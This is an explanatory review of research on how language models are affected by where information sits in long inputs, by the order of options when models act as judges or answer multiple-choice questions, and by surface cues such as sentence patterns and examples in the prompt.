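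Newer models didn't always do better on other tasks either. On multiple-choice science questions with 8,000 tokens of filler, MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 22 points in the middle and MiMo-v2-Flash lost 6. All nine models lost points, but only Qwen2.5-7B's 40-point loss was clearly too large to be chance.

Developers publish little about how position affects their latest models' accuracy. On 10 May 2026, Zhang and colleagues checked the official results for the four newer models and found none of seven well-known families of long-input tests in the main tables. Those tables mostly covered coding, general knowledge and tasks that require using tools, and a high score on these doesn't show how accuracy varies with position. Scores for one model also can't be assumed to hold for the next, because newer models sometimes did better than their predecessors from the same developer and sometimes did worse.

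### Length, distance and competing passages

A long input could lower accuracy even if models used information equally well at every position. To test this, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* put the evidence at the beginning, the question at the end and filler in between. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite the evidence and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on those 970 fell by 24.2% compared with the short versions. Because the recitation was a separate request, it doesn't show that the model retrieved the evidence while answering.

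The next experiment masked the filler, so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score on a simple addition task still fell from 97% to 47%, and its score on school maths fell from 86.1% to 66.5%. Masked tokens receive no attention, so the loss can't be explained by the filler distracting the model or spreading its attention thin, but it could be explained by the distance between the evidence and the question.

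Another experiment removed that distance by putting the evidence right before the question and adding up to 30,000 spaces before both. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral 7B up to 17. This time the models could attend to the extra tokens, which could have drawn attention away from the evidence. Each experiment therefore removes only one of two possible causes, distance and extra tokens. Together they show that a long input can hurt performance even when the evidence is in a good position, but they don't show that length does harm apart from those two causes. The effect also depends on the model. With spaces between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks.

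The length of the relevant passage also matters. *Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues, 2025) tested short, medium and long passages containing the answer, while keeping the irrelevant documents fixed at about 20,000 tokens. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 48% of biomedical questions correctly with short passages and 73% with long ones. With short passages, its accuracy fell from 94% when the passage came first to 33% when it came near the end. With long passages, accuracy fell only from 84% to 65%.

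Gemini scored 96% when given only the short passages, so they contained enough information to answer the questions. But longer passages made up a larger share of the input, and in the biomedical set they stated the answer more than once. Either difference could explain the gain. Gemini's bias toward early content is also the opposite of what Veseli and colleagues found in nearly full context windows, so no single ranking of positions holds for all models and tasks.

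Irrelevant text can do more harm when it resembles the answer passage. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept the input length fixed and varied the share of misleading passages, which were about the right subject but lacked the answer. They shuffled all the passages so that no type would benefit from its position. With 128,000 tokens of input, the first 10% of misleading passages accounted for 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss in accuracy on one set of questions.

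Their explanation follows from softmax. In a long input, if a share p of the irrelevant passages is misleading, the attention that reaches the answer passage is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + p\,(r-1)}$$

where r is how many times more attention a misleading passage attracts than a harmless one of the same length. If its attention logits are higher by 4, r is about 55. Making 10% of the passages misleading then removes about 84% of the attention on the answer, and making all of them misleading removes 98%. This may also be why maths problems hurt the models in Zhang and colleagues' tests so much more than ordinary prose did.

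### Finding the right place and still answering wrongly

A model can encode where the answer is and still answer incorrectly. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) repeated the two tasks from *Lost in the Middle* with Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and a Gemma model, using 100 key–value pairs or 30 documents. For each layer, they trained a probe to predict the relevant item's location from the vector of the last input token.

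On the key–value task, the best probe found the right location almost perfectly, even when the model gave the wrong value. On the document task, the best probe was more accurate than the model's answers at every position. The probes needed vectors from later layers to reach their best accuracy on items in the middle. When Lu and colleagues tested inputs with more documents, the model tended to answer less accurately for positions that the probes could identify only in later layers. This may be because the model then has fewer layers left to retrieve and use the content.

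As with other probes, this probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe also predicts only which of 30 documents is relevant, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model might locate a document but fail to turn its content into an answer.

### Three ways to retrieve a paired item

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, changed such location information inside models to see how the answers changed, using simple lists of pairs. Take the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by the question of what Tim loves. A model could find "tea" in three ways:

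- A positional index records that Tim is in the fourth pair, and the model retrieves the item from that pair.
- A lexical link uses the name "Tim" to find the item paired with it.
- A direct pointer leads to the word "tea" itself.

All three normally give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and asked what Ann loves. They then copied the last token's vector from this run into the run on the first text, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer. The table shows the answer the model would be expected to give for the first text, depending on which part of the copied information it uses.

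| Information in the copied vector | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| Positional index: the second pair | jam |
| Lexical link: the item paired with Ann | ale |
| Direct pointer: the word "pie" | pie |
| None that the model uses | tea |

In lists of 20 groups, the positional index almost completely determined Gemma 2 2B's answer when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. The rest mostly followed the lexical link or the direct pointer, or came from groups near the indexed one. In the middle, the index indicated a region of the list more than a particular group. Nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

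The causal mask helps explain why models need a pointer. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the answer "Tim" comes before "tea" in the text, so Tim's vector can't contain information about tea. The token "tea" can carry a pointer back to Tim instead. To check that they had copied a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the vector from a second text whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the first. The model didn't answer "cod", but it did when they copied the vector one layer later, after retrieval.

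They then described the combined effect with a simple formula. If the index, the link and the pointer indicate groups P, L and R, the score of group i is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid P, \sigma_P^2) + w_L\,\mathbf{1}[i = L] + w_R\,\mathbf{1}[i = R]$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on P. Its width, σ, is larger when P is in the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms raises the score of one group. When the formula was fitted to Gemma 2 2B, its predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using only an exact positional index gave 0.44, slightly less than assigning every group the same probability.

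A blurred index doesn't have to cause errors in ordinary text, because the other two mechanisms can still identify the right group. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the index agree with either the link or the pointer, the model consistently chose the item that both indicated. But when they tested Gemma 2 2B with 10,000 tokens of filler spread among the groups, the lexical link weakened and the index became almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest that this combination might explain the loss in the middle. It would also fit a preference for late content, since the index remained stronger in the second half. However, they used artificial sentences and did not show that the combination causes errors in real documents.

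### Naming the last items of a short list

A question like "What is the second-to-last item?" doesn't name the item, so the model can't find it by matching words and has to use its position. Unlike in cases of position bias, position should decide the answer here.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *The Position Curse* that models which can locate a single fact among hundreds of thousands of tokens often fail to identify an item by its position, even in a very short list. With its reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, named the wrong letter 27% of the time when asked for the second-to-last letter of "X, V, Z, Y". It usually failed to repeat the second-to-last branch of a piece of code that had only two branches.

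In the main tests, models saw three solved examples and then a list of 5, 10 or 20 items. They had to name the item at a given position or give the position of a named item, counting from the start, from the end or from another item. With 20 letters, Qwen3.5-9B was right 83.9% of the time when counting from the start, but 16.1% of the time when asked for the item at a given position from the end. Zhang and colleagues found the same gap between forward and backward questions in other open models and in closed ones.

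Qwen3.5-9B reported the length of the lists with 100% accuracy, so the models' ability to count doesn't explain the gap. To count backwards, however, a model that numbers the items as it reads must also combine the list's length with the requested position. For example, the third item from the end of a 20-item list is the eighteenth from the start. Qwen3.5-4B instead tended to give the same few answers regardless of the backward position requested, which suggests that it had learned a shortcut.

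Reasoning before answering helped the larger models. With up to 256 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved from 63% to 94% on average across the forward and backward tasks. Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B improved little or got slightly worse.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on roughly 70,000 questions about positions, most of which involved counting backwards or from another item. They used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They tested the models on PyIndex, a set of short Python expressions that pick items from a list. Qwen3.5-4B's score rose from 32.2% to 70.8%. For expressions that count from the end, it rose from 17% to 71%, so the architecture does not make these questions impossible.

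Training all of the model's weights raised its overall PyIndex score only to 36.2%. However, that run covered only a fifth of the training set and used a lower learning rate than the LoRA run, which covered the whole set, so the comparison doesn't show that LoRA is the better method. Even with LoRA, the model correctly answered only 44% of the hardest expressions, in which the item at one position gives the position of the next item to retrieve.

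## Does the order of the options still sway a model's choice?

Order still affects many models' choices. But when researchers gave the same pairs of answers to older and newer models acting as judges, the 2026 models were far less sensitive to order than the 2024 models. The effect also depends on the task. When the order was swapped, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict in 13% of pairs on one set of chatbot answers and in 46% on a set of similar summaries. Models also favour some options on multiple-choice questions, although it's often unclear whether they favour a letter or a place in the list.

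By 2024, researchers had shown that language models often changed their judgement of which of two answers was better when the answers swapped places. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports flip rates of 25% to 50% in earlier studies. Models were also biased towards particular multiple-choice options, which a 2024 paper cited in *GYROval* (2026) attributed mostly to the option letters. *GYROval* also cites work by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the option in a single position up to 92% of the time.

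### Four studies of judges

Results published in 2026 seem to conflict. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) conclude in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that position bias has "almost disappeared" from the language-model judges of 2026. But flip rates in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *BayesJudge* that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second of two summaries, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was nearly neutral. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found preferences ranging from almost none to strong. The table shows how the studies differed.

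| Study | Judges | Pairs | Answers | Ties | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukassen and colleagues | 5 from 2026, 2 from 2024 | 439 | One preferred and one rejected answer | Not allowed | Flips, minus changes when the same prompt is repeated |
| *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* | 4 from 2024 and 2025 | 1,200 | Very similar summaries of equal length | Not allowed in the main test | Flips |
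| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000 | Summaries from 16 systems | Allowed | Same slot chosen in both orders |
| Norman and colleagues | 21 from 2024 to 2026 | 2,391 | Chatbot answers from MT-Bench | Included in the human labels | Distance of the first slot's share from 50% |

### Newer judges

Lukassen and colleagues give the best evidence of progress because their old and new judges saw the same prompts. Each judge was instructed to ignore the order of the answers and had to write a short explanation before choosing. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 41% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped and 4% when the same prompt was repeated, a difference of 37 percentage points. For GPT-4o the difference was 21 points. Among the five judges from 2026, it was 1 point for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 6 points for Claude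 Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B.

Only the result for Gemini 3.8 Flash could easily be due to chance. The margins of error for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B reach 9 and 10 points, so "almost disappeared" fits the other three judges better. Subtracting the verdict changes that happen by chance also makes these two judges look more consistent than they are in use. Both changed about 15% of their verdicts when the options were swapped, and about 9% when the input stayed the same.

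Position bias is still common in typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of these models and found a bias of 8 to 24 points in all of them. Two of the eight, Perplexity Decider (8 points) and Clef (14 points), are versions of Qwen3.8-27B with further training. Qwen itself had a bias of 6 points. The increase could come from answering without an explanation, from the extra training or from the format of the request.

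Newer models didn't always do better in Norman and colleagues' tests. The rates at which GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 chose the first slot were 8.3 and 9.4 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 4.5 points for the older GPT-4o. Before the tests, the researchers predicted that both newer models and Gemini 3.1 Pro would stay below 5 points because all three can reason before answering, but only Gemini did, at 3.8. However, the researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so the failed prediction is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

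### Close pairs and hard pairs

Part of the conflict probably comes from how hard it was to choose between the answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases*, four language models summarised 200 Guardian science articles, and an automatic procedure kept each summary to about 10% of the article's length. The summaries were close to paraphrases of each other. When two answers are almost equally good, even a slight position bias can determine which one a model chooses.

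The summaries Zhang and colleagues used were also hard to rank. They came from an older collection in which eight people had rated each summary. On average, the raters disagreed about as much as if they had split evenly between two verdicts.

The typed decision models show the effect of uncertainty more directly, because they output probabilities. Across most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests of irrelevant cues, including order, 30% of verdicts flipped when the model had assigned its choice a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% when the probability was above 0.9.

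Harder questions can also make judges more sensitive to order when one answer is objectively right. Norman and colleagues compared MT-Bench with JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs that includes maths and coding. The median flip rate of 16 judges rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 13% to 38%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped about 40% less often on the harder set. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) also reports that sensitivity to order varies widely between judges and datasets.

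One result seems to count against this explanation. Among the Guardian summaries, the pairs on which a judge flipped were hardly more similar in wording than those on which it was consistent (0.876 and 0.868, where the maximum is 1). However, nearly all the pairs were very similar, so there was little room for a difference, and two summaries can share most of their wording without being equally good.

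*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the pairs of answers that contribute most to measured inconsistency often matter least for ranking the systems that produced them. This is reassuring only if each system's answers appear equally often in both positions. If a developer always puts one system's answer second, a judge that prefers the second position will favour that system in every close pair.

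### Flips, net preferences and explanations

The results also conflict partly because the studies measure position bias differently. When the article came before the summaries, GPT-5-mini chose the first slot in both orders for 15.4% of the Guardian pairs and the second slot in both orders for 11.7%, a flip rate of 27.1%. Because these opposing biases nearly cancelled out, it chose the first slot in 51.9% of all judgements, only 1.9 points from an even split. It would have been one of the least biased judges by Norman and colleagues' measure.

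Measuring bias on identical answers can also hide sensitivity to order. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of identical answers and found a net preference for either position of at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the judges were allowed to declare a tie. One of them, GPT-4o, changed 26% of its verdicts in Lukassen and colleagues' test.

The choice of measure can't explain why the two studies' results for Claude Haiku 4.5 differ. Norman and colleagues found a net preference of 4.1 points. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the model chose the second slot in both orders for 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders for one pair. If these counts cover the full sample of 1,000 pairs, its flip rate was at least 79%, even though it could have declared a tie.

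The prompt may have contributed to the bias, along with the difficulty of ranking the summaries. Zhang and colleagues asked for a single letter, whereas Norman and colleagues' judges also gave reasons. Soumik's results suggest that explaining a verdict can help. Claude Sonnet 4 judged each pair in both orders, and Soumik recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. Ties fell from 32.8% of pairs to 12.5% when the judge first had to reason step by step and score five criteria, though the judge itself may have declared some of these ties. But answering with a single letter doesn't always cause a strong bias. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the same prompt as Claude Haiku 4.5 and chose the same slot in both orders for only 106 pairs, the first slot in 38 and the second in 68.

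The layout of the prompt can reverse a judge's preference for one position. When the article came before the Guardian summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second for 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Describing a judge as preferring the first or second answer can therefore be misleading without giving the prompt.

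These differences explain much of the conflict, but how much each contributes is unknown. None of Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 judges appeared in the other three studies. Testing them on the Guardian summaries, with and without an explanation, would show whether their stability extends to closer pairs.

### Letter or place in the list?

In multiple-choice questions, the options usually carry the letters A to D in that order, so a model that prefers the letter D makes the same choices as one that prefers the last place. A researcher can separate the two preferences by labelling the options out of order or by removing the letters. If the labels run D, A, B, C, for example, a model that prefers the letter A picks the second option, while one that prefers first place picks the first.

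Most recent measurements don't separate a preference for an option's letter from a preference for its position. *SCOPE* (2025) found that the ChatGPT and Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash most often chose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) put the correct answer in each of the four positions and found that some models avoided option D. The paper acknowledges that this could be a reaction to the letter or to the position.

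*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) removed the letters from the options, but it studied models that write multiple-choice questions instead of answering them. With letters, Llama models often made A the right answer, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to favour B, and nearly all models used D too rarely. Without letters, the right answers shifted towards first place. Models can therefore favour a position even without letters, and in this task the letters seem to have reduced that preference.

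*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) used 5% of the questions to estimate how strongly models favoured each answer letter, then corrected the answers to the rest accordingly. Before the correction, answers that changed with the order of the options leaned towards the favoured letters. On four-option questions, the average similarity between this lean and the estimated preferences was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match, but −0.10 when the researchers shuffled the preferences among the letters. The correction spread the changing answers more evenly across the letters but barely reduced how often answers changed. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a letter from the effect of its place, because the letters stayed in the same places while the options rotated.

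A preference for a slot is easier to separate from the use of an option's content. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the answer options of legal questions without the questions, and put the right answer in each of the four slots in turn. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy with the right answer in slot j is just the rate q_j at which it chooses that slot. Since these rates add up to 1, so must the four accuracies:

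$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} P(\text{correct} \mid \text{right answer in slot } j) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} q_j = 1$$

Amazon's Nova Pro had a slot preference, and its average accuracy was 27.1%, not clearly better than the 25% expected from guessing. Another model averaged 35.7%, so it must also have used the content of the options. GPT-5.6 had almost no slot preference, but it used a different shortcut, as it was the best at finding the right answer without seeing the question.

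### Does allowing ties help?

Zhang and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from forced choices alone how often a judge sees no difference between two answers. Suppose a judge chooses answer X over answer Y in 60% of forced choices. If ties were allowed, it might choose X 60% of the time and Y 40%, or it might choose X 30% of the time, Y 20% and a tie 50%. Both are consistent with the forced choices, because in each case X gets 60% of the verdicts that aren't ties.

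Letting judges declare a tie doesn't reliably make them more consistent. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases*, adding a tie option increased total disagreement between the two orders in six of eight combinations of judge and layout. With the article first, GPT-5-mini reversed its preference in 12.8% of pairs instead of 27.1%, but in another 26.4% it declared a tie in only one of the two orders. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, but its disagreement still rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, because mentioning the option changed its other choices.

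A tie option worked better when combined with reflection, in which the judge analysed each summary separately before comparing them on four criteria, such as coherence. Together, the two changes cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging on the same criteria without them. That baseline makes the improvement look larger, because judging by criteria had usually increased disagreement. The combined method also had lower disagreement than a forced choice of the better summary in seven of eight settings, although the judge answers somewhat different questions in the two methods.

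Much of this consistency came from ties. In both orders, the judges declared a tie in 51% to 67% of comparisons and chose the same winner in only 9% to 29%. Ties may be right for near-paraphrases, but the study had no human verdicts to check them against. So many ties also give little information about which summary is better.

### What judging in both orders can and can't fix

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and combine the results. Zhang and colleagues show why this cancels a preference for one slot. They use log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of choosing X divided by the probability of choosing Y. If θ is the judge's preference for X over Y and β is its preference for the first slot, the log-odds are

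$$\ell_{\text{X first}} = 2\theta + 2\beta, \qquad \ell_{\text{X second}} = 2\theta - 2\beta$$

Their average is 2θ, so β cancels out. Half their difference is 2β, which measures the slot preference. Zhang and colleagues estimated β at −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If a judge considers two summaries equally good, it would therefore be about 1.2, 3 and 110 times as likely, respectively, to choose the one in the second slot as the one in the first. The calculation assumes that the slot preference is equally strong for every pair.

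The remaining θ is the judge's own preference, which may be wrong. If a judge prefers X only because it is longer, X has the same advantage in both orders, and averaging preserves it. In Norman and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4-mini had a net slot preference of only 1.3 points, but it agreed with the human labels on MT-Bench less often than any of the other 20 judges. *DIAL* (2026) therefore treats removing order effects and matching human preferences as separate steps, and uses a limited number of human comparisons for the second.

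Averaging also can't recover a preference that doesn't appear in the judge's verdicts. If Claude Haiku 4.5 chooses the second slot in both orders, each summary gets one vote. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, the same summary would have won in both orders for at most 92 of the 1,000 pairs. For the typed decision models, Lukassen and colleagues averaged probabilities instead of verdicts. This removed the position bias but required twice the computation, and it changed accuracy by only −0.2 to +3.8 points.

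Soumik compared nine remedies, including judging in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts disagreed. The table shows how three of them changed agreement with the correct or human verdict, in percentage points. In the combined method, the model reasons step by step, scores the answers on five criteria and judges in both orders. The tests used 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better but the other looks appealing on the surface.

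| Judge | MT-Bench: both orders | Reasoning first | Combined | LLMBar: both orders | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −7.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | +7.2 | +11.5 | −4.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −11.1 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −6.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | +2.0 | +7.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |

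Many of the smaller changes could be chance, but judging in both orders clearly lowered the scores of three judges on LLMBar, because a recorded tie is always wrong there. On MT-Bench it is sometimes right, since the human labels include ties. A single judgement would be right on half of the flipped pairs on average, so recording them all as ties on LLMBar lowers accuracy by about half the flip rate. GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points would correspond to a flip rate of about 22%, close to the 26% in Lukassen and colleagues' test. When comparing two systems, counting a disagreement as half a win for each would avoid this loss.

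For multiple-choice questions, the equivalent remedy is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders and take a majority vote. *PageRecall* (2026) did this after its system had chosen D, the last option, in 22 of 50 answers. Using three orders raised accuracy from 85.4% to 90.2% on a small development set, a gain of only two questions. Because the options move while the letters stay in order, the method counteracts a preference for a letter as well as for a position. It can also require many runs. *GYROval* reports that Brucks and Toubia removed GPT-4's bias only by combining the answers to 32 versions of the prompt.

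## Which other surface cues do language models use in place of meaning?

Language models respond to the grammatical pattern of a question, to surnames and to words that happen to appear with a particular label in the prompt's examples, as well as to position, shared words and possibly text length. Larger models often rely on such cues as much as smaller models in the same family do. Step-by-step reasoning has reduced some of the errors these cues cause and increased others.

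### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Questions about one subject often share a grammatical pattern, so a model can learn to connect the pattern itself with the subject. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The second question is nonsense, but its parts of speech come in the same order as in the first.

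To study this under controlled conditions, Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 sentences built from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a person's occupation, had its own grammatical pattern. They kept the wording vague so that the words wouldn't reveal the kind of fact (for example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country).

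They then tested each fact with its own pattern and with patterns from other subject areas, using five kinds of wording. The table illustrates each kind with the Paris question and gives the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions.

| Wording | Illustration | Same subject area | Different subject area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, as in training | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
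| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new pattern | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The antonym result is the most informative, because a model that understood the sentences would also do well with the exact wording and with synonyms. When a sentence says that a place "rarely connects to" something, the name of its country is no longer the right answer, but the model still gave that name just as often. Memorised pairs of names can't fully explain this, because a model that always paired Paris with France would do so with any pattern. However, not every antonym sentence reverses the meaning. One changes "have" to "lack" and "association" to "detachment", and the two changes cancel out.

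With random words, accuracy was only 0.13, despite the "France" example, so the order of the parts of speech was rarely enough by itself. The model also needed a fairly normal sentence.

The drop between subject areas is harder to interpret. Because the sentences were vague, only the pattern indicated which kind of fact to give. OLMo-2 7B answered "province" when Catalonia appeared in the pattern used for stating what kind of thing something is. Shaib and colleagues counted this as an error because the original fact was "Spain", but it is a reasonable answer given the training data. The experiment shows that models can learn to rely on a sentence pattern when the words don't identify the kind of fact, but not that they would prefer the pattern to informative words.

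### Tests on released models

Shaib and colleagues also tested models as released, on tasks such as judging whether a short message is positive or negative. They compared combinations of message and instruction that they considered familiar to the model with combinations they considered unfamiliar. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, OLMo-2 7B scored 0.85 on familiar combinations and 0.48 on unfamiliar ones, GPT-4o-mini scored 1.00 and 0.44, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

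These gaps are weaker evidence than they look. Shaib and colleagues couldn't see which combinations had occurred in training, so they counted a combination as familiar if the model answered it correctly with the exact wording. But rewording an instruction that worked will usually give better results than rewording one that failed, whatever caused the failure. Some groups also seem to have been very small, since all of Llama's scores on familiar combinations in this task are multiples of one sixth. Only OLMo-2 is known to have been trained on these tasks, and Shaib and colleagues call their conclusions about GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They tested no reasoning models.

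Some individual answers show a model ignoring meaning. When GPT-4o-mini was asked what the attitude of a message was *not*, it replied that the attitude was positive, which was the right answer to the same question without the "not".

### Cues from examples in the prompt

A model can also pick up a shortcut from the prompt, without any change to its weights. Song and colleagues call such shortcuts "acquired". If every example that mentions flowers is labelled "positive", the model may also label a complaint about flowers as positive. The cue can also be a writing style, or a broader concept such as cities, if they appear only in negative examples. The model can also become more likely to choose a label that appears often in the examples, regardless of the text. *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argues that models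 also remember links from training between a feature and a label within a particular task.

An extreme case is a prompt whose examples all have the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight examples labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models had 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions. They preferred "dog" to "cat" in at most 12% of cases, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Changing one label to "dog" raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0% to 42%.

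Answering "cat" isn't clearly a mistake here, because eight identical labels are good evidence that the task is always to write "cat". But the models could apparently still work out the usual answer. Liu read off the answer favoured by the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B and found that it was almost always "dog", which the later layers reversed. In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the attention outputs of three layers with those from a prompt with balanced labels, and the probability of "dog" rose from 0.05 to 0.43, close to the 0.44 it had with the balanced prompt. The examples had therefore suppressed an answer the model could produce.

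Misleading examples can harm a model's performance even when they are in the minority. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, found that a single example following the wrong rule made models substantially worse at inferring the right one.

### Six cues in Shortcut Suite

In 2024, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight language models on six kinds of cue in natural language inference. They called the collection Shortcut Suite. Three of its sets come from HANS, where the second sentence repeats words from the first in any order, repeats a run of consecutive words, or repeats a complete clause. The other three alter ordinary sentence pairs without changing the right answer:

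- The negation set adds a true statement such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence.
- The position set repeats a phrase such as "red is red" five times at the beginning or end of a sentence.
- The style set rewrites the first sentence in the style of the Bible.

The table shows accuracy in percent when the models answered directly and when they were prompted to reason step by step. For the three HANS sets, it covers only the pairs where the overlap is misleading.

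| Cue | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, step by step | Llama 2 70B, direct | Llama 2 70B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary pairs) | 85.6 | 81.3 | 57.7 | 60.3 |
| Shared words | 100.0 | 100.0 | 40.7 | 69.7 |
| Consecutive words | 73.5 | 61.3 | 53.8 | 44.7 |
| Complete clause | 80.0 | 94.0 | 34.9 | 25.3 |
| Negation | 54.3 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 56.6 |
| Position | 67.4 | 75.2 | 53.9 | 53.7 |
| Bible style | 70.0 | 69.3 | 52.7 | 52.3 |

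Shared words alone never misled GPT-4, but adding an irrelevant negation lowered its score by 31 points. The negation also made it answer "contradiction" more often, as one would expect if it treated negation as a sign of contradiction. Some of the drop may come from the strangeness of the added text, since repeating "red is red", which contains no negation, lowered GPT-4's score by 18 points.

These models are now old, and more recent tests of reasoning models have mostly used other cues.

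### When an obvious cue conflicts with an unstated requirement

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? Most models recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the error to the stated distance, which is more prominent than the unstated requirement. *BrainBench* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 40% on questions of this kind and suggests that models have learned to recommend walking because that is usually right for short trips.

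Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how distance affected the answers of seven open models. They varied it from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, for which walking is fine if the shop is near. If s(d) is the log-odds of "walk" over "drive" at distance d, the results approximately followed

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

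where δ is a negative number that differs between models. Needing the car made driving more likely by a roughly constant amount, but the preference for walking still depended on distance. A model that treated the car as essential would favour driving at every distance. Six of the seven models recommended walking at 100 metres. GPT-OSS-120B recommended driving, but mainly because it had only a weak preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away.

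A correct answer can therefore also come from a shortcut, such as always choosing the more cautious option. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removed the requirement, for example by replacing a couch with a lamp that is easy to carry. They measured

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

where p_A is how often the model chooses the more demanding option when the requirement applies, and p_R is how often it does so when the requirement is absent. A model that always chooses that option has a perfect p_A but an S of 0.

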